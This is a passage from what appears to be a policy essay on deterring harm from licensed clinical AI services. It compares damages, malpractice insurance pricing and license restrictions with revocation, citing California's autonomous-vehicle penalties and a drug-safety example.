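Damages can deter a company in the same way as revocation, except that the company weighs an expected payment instead of lost profit. Their advantage is that they grow with the harm. If a flaw injures 40 patients and each recovers $500,000, the company or its insurer owes $20 million, even if the state never acts. But damages do not stop a service that is still hurting people, and Cicero's cap or a company's limited assets could reduce what patients recover. The AMA's approach, which assigns liability according to who knew what, would make the outcome harder to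 predict.

Evidence that malpractice liability makes physicians safer is weak. Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies in 2020, and most found no link between the risk of malpractice claims and the quality of care. Insurance usually covers malpractice payments, and many insurers charge physicians in the same specialty and area similar premiums whatever their record. AI companies might respond more strongly to liability if insurers based each service's premium on its own results.

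Insurance could then turn a small chance of a large loss into a regular bill. If an insurer charged $4 million less a year for a service with independently tested updates, the company in the earlier example would do the tests to get the discount, even if the state never checked. Saparning wants insurers to refuse coverage to any system without a valid certificate, and under Cicero's bill a company without malpractice insurance could not get a license. But insurers need data on past claims to set such prices, and there have been few claims involving clinical AI.

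Narrowing a license is often a more believable threat than revoking it. Besides revocation, Cicero's director could issue a reprimand, impose a fine or probation, or restrict the license. After its experience with Cruise, California added intermediate penalties. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes limits on the size of a fleet and on where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. The state can also restrict hours or require a person in the car. A company can ask the state to lift a limit by submitting data showing that it has fixed the problem.

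A milder penalty can deter as much as a harsh one if the state uses it more often. Suppose a restriction halves the profit of the $2-million-a-month service for a year, costing it $12 million. A 40 percent chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $4.8 million, the same as a 10 percent chance of a 24-month bar. Most patients would keep their care during the restriction.

A restriction works only if it covers every task the fault affects. If a service overlooks high potassium, barring it from renewing lisinopril would not be enough, because losartan and spironolactone, two other common blood pressure drugs, can raise potassium too.
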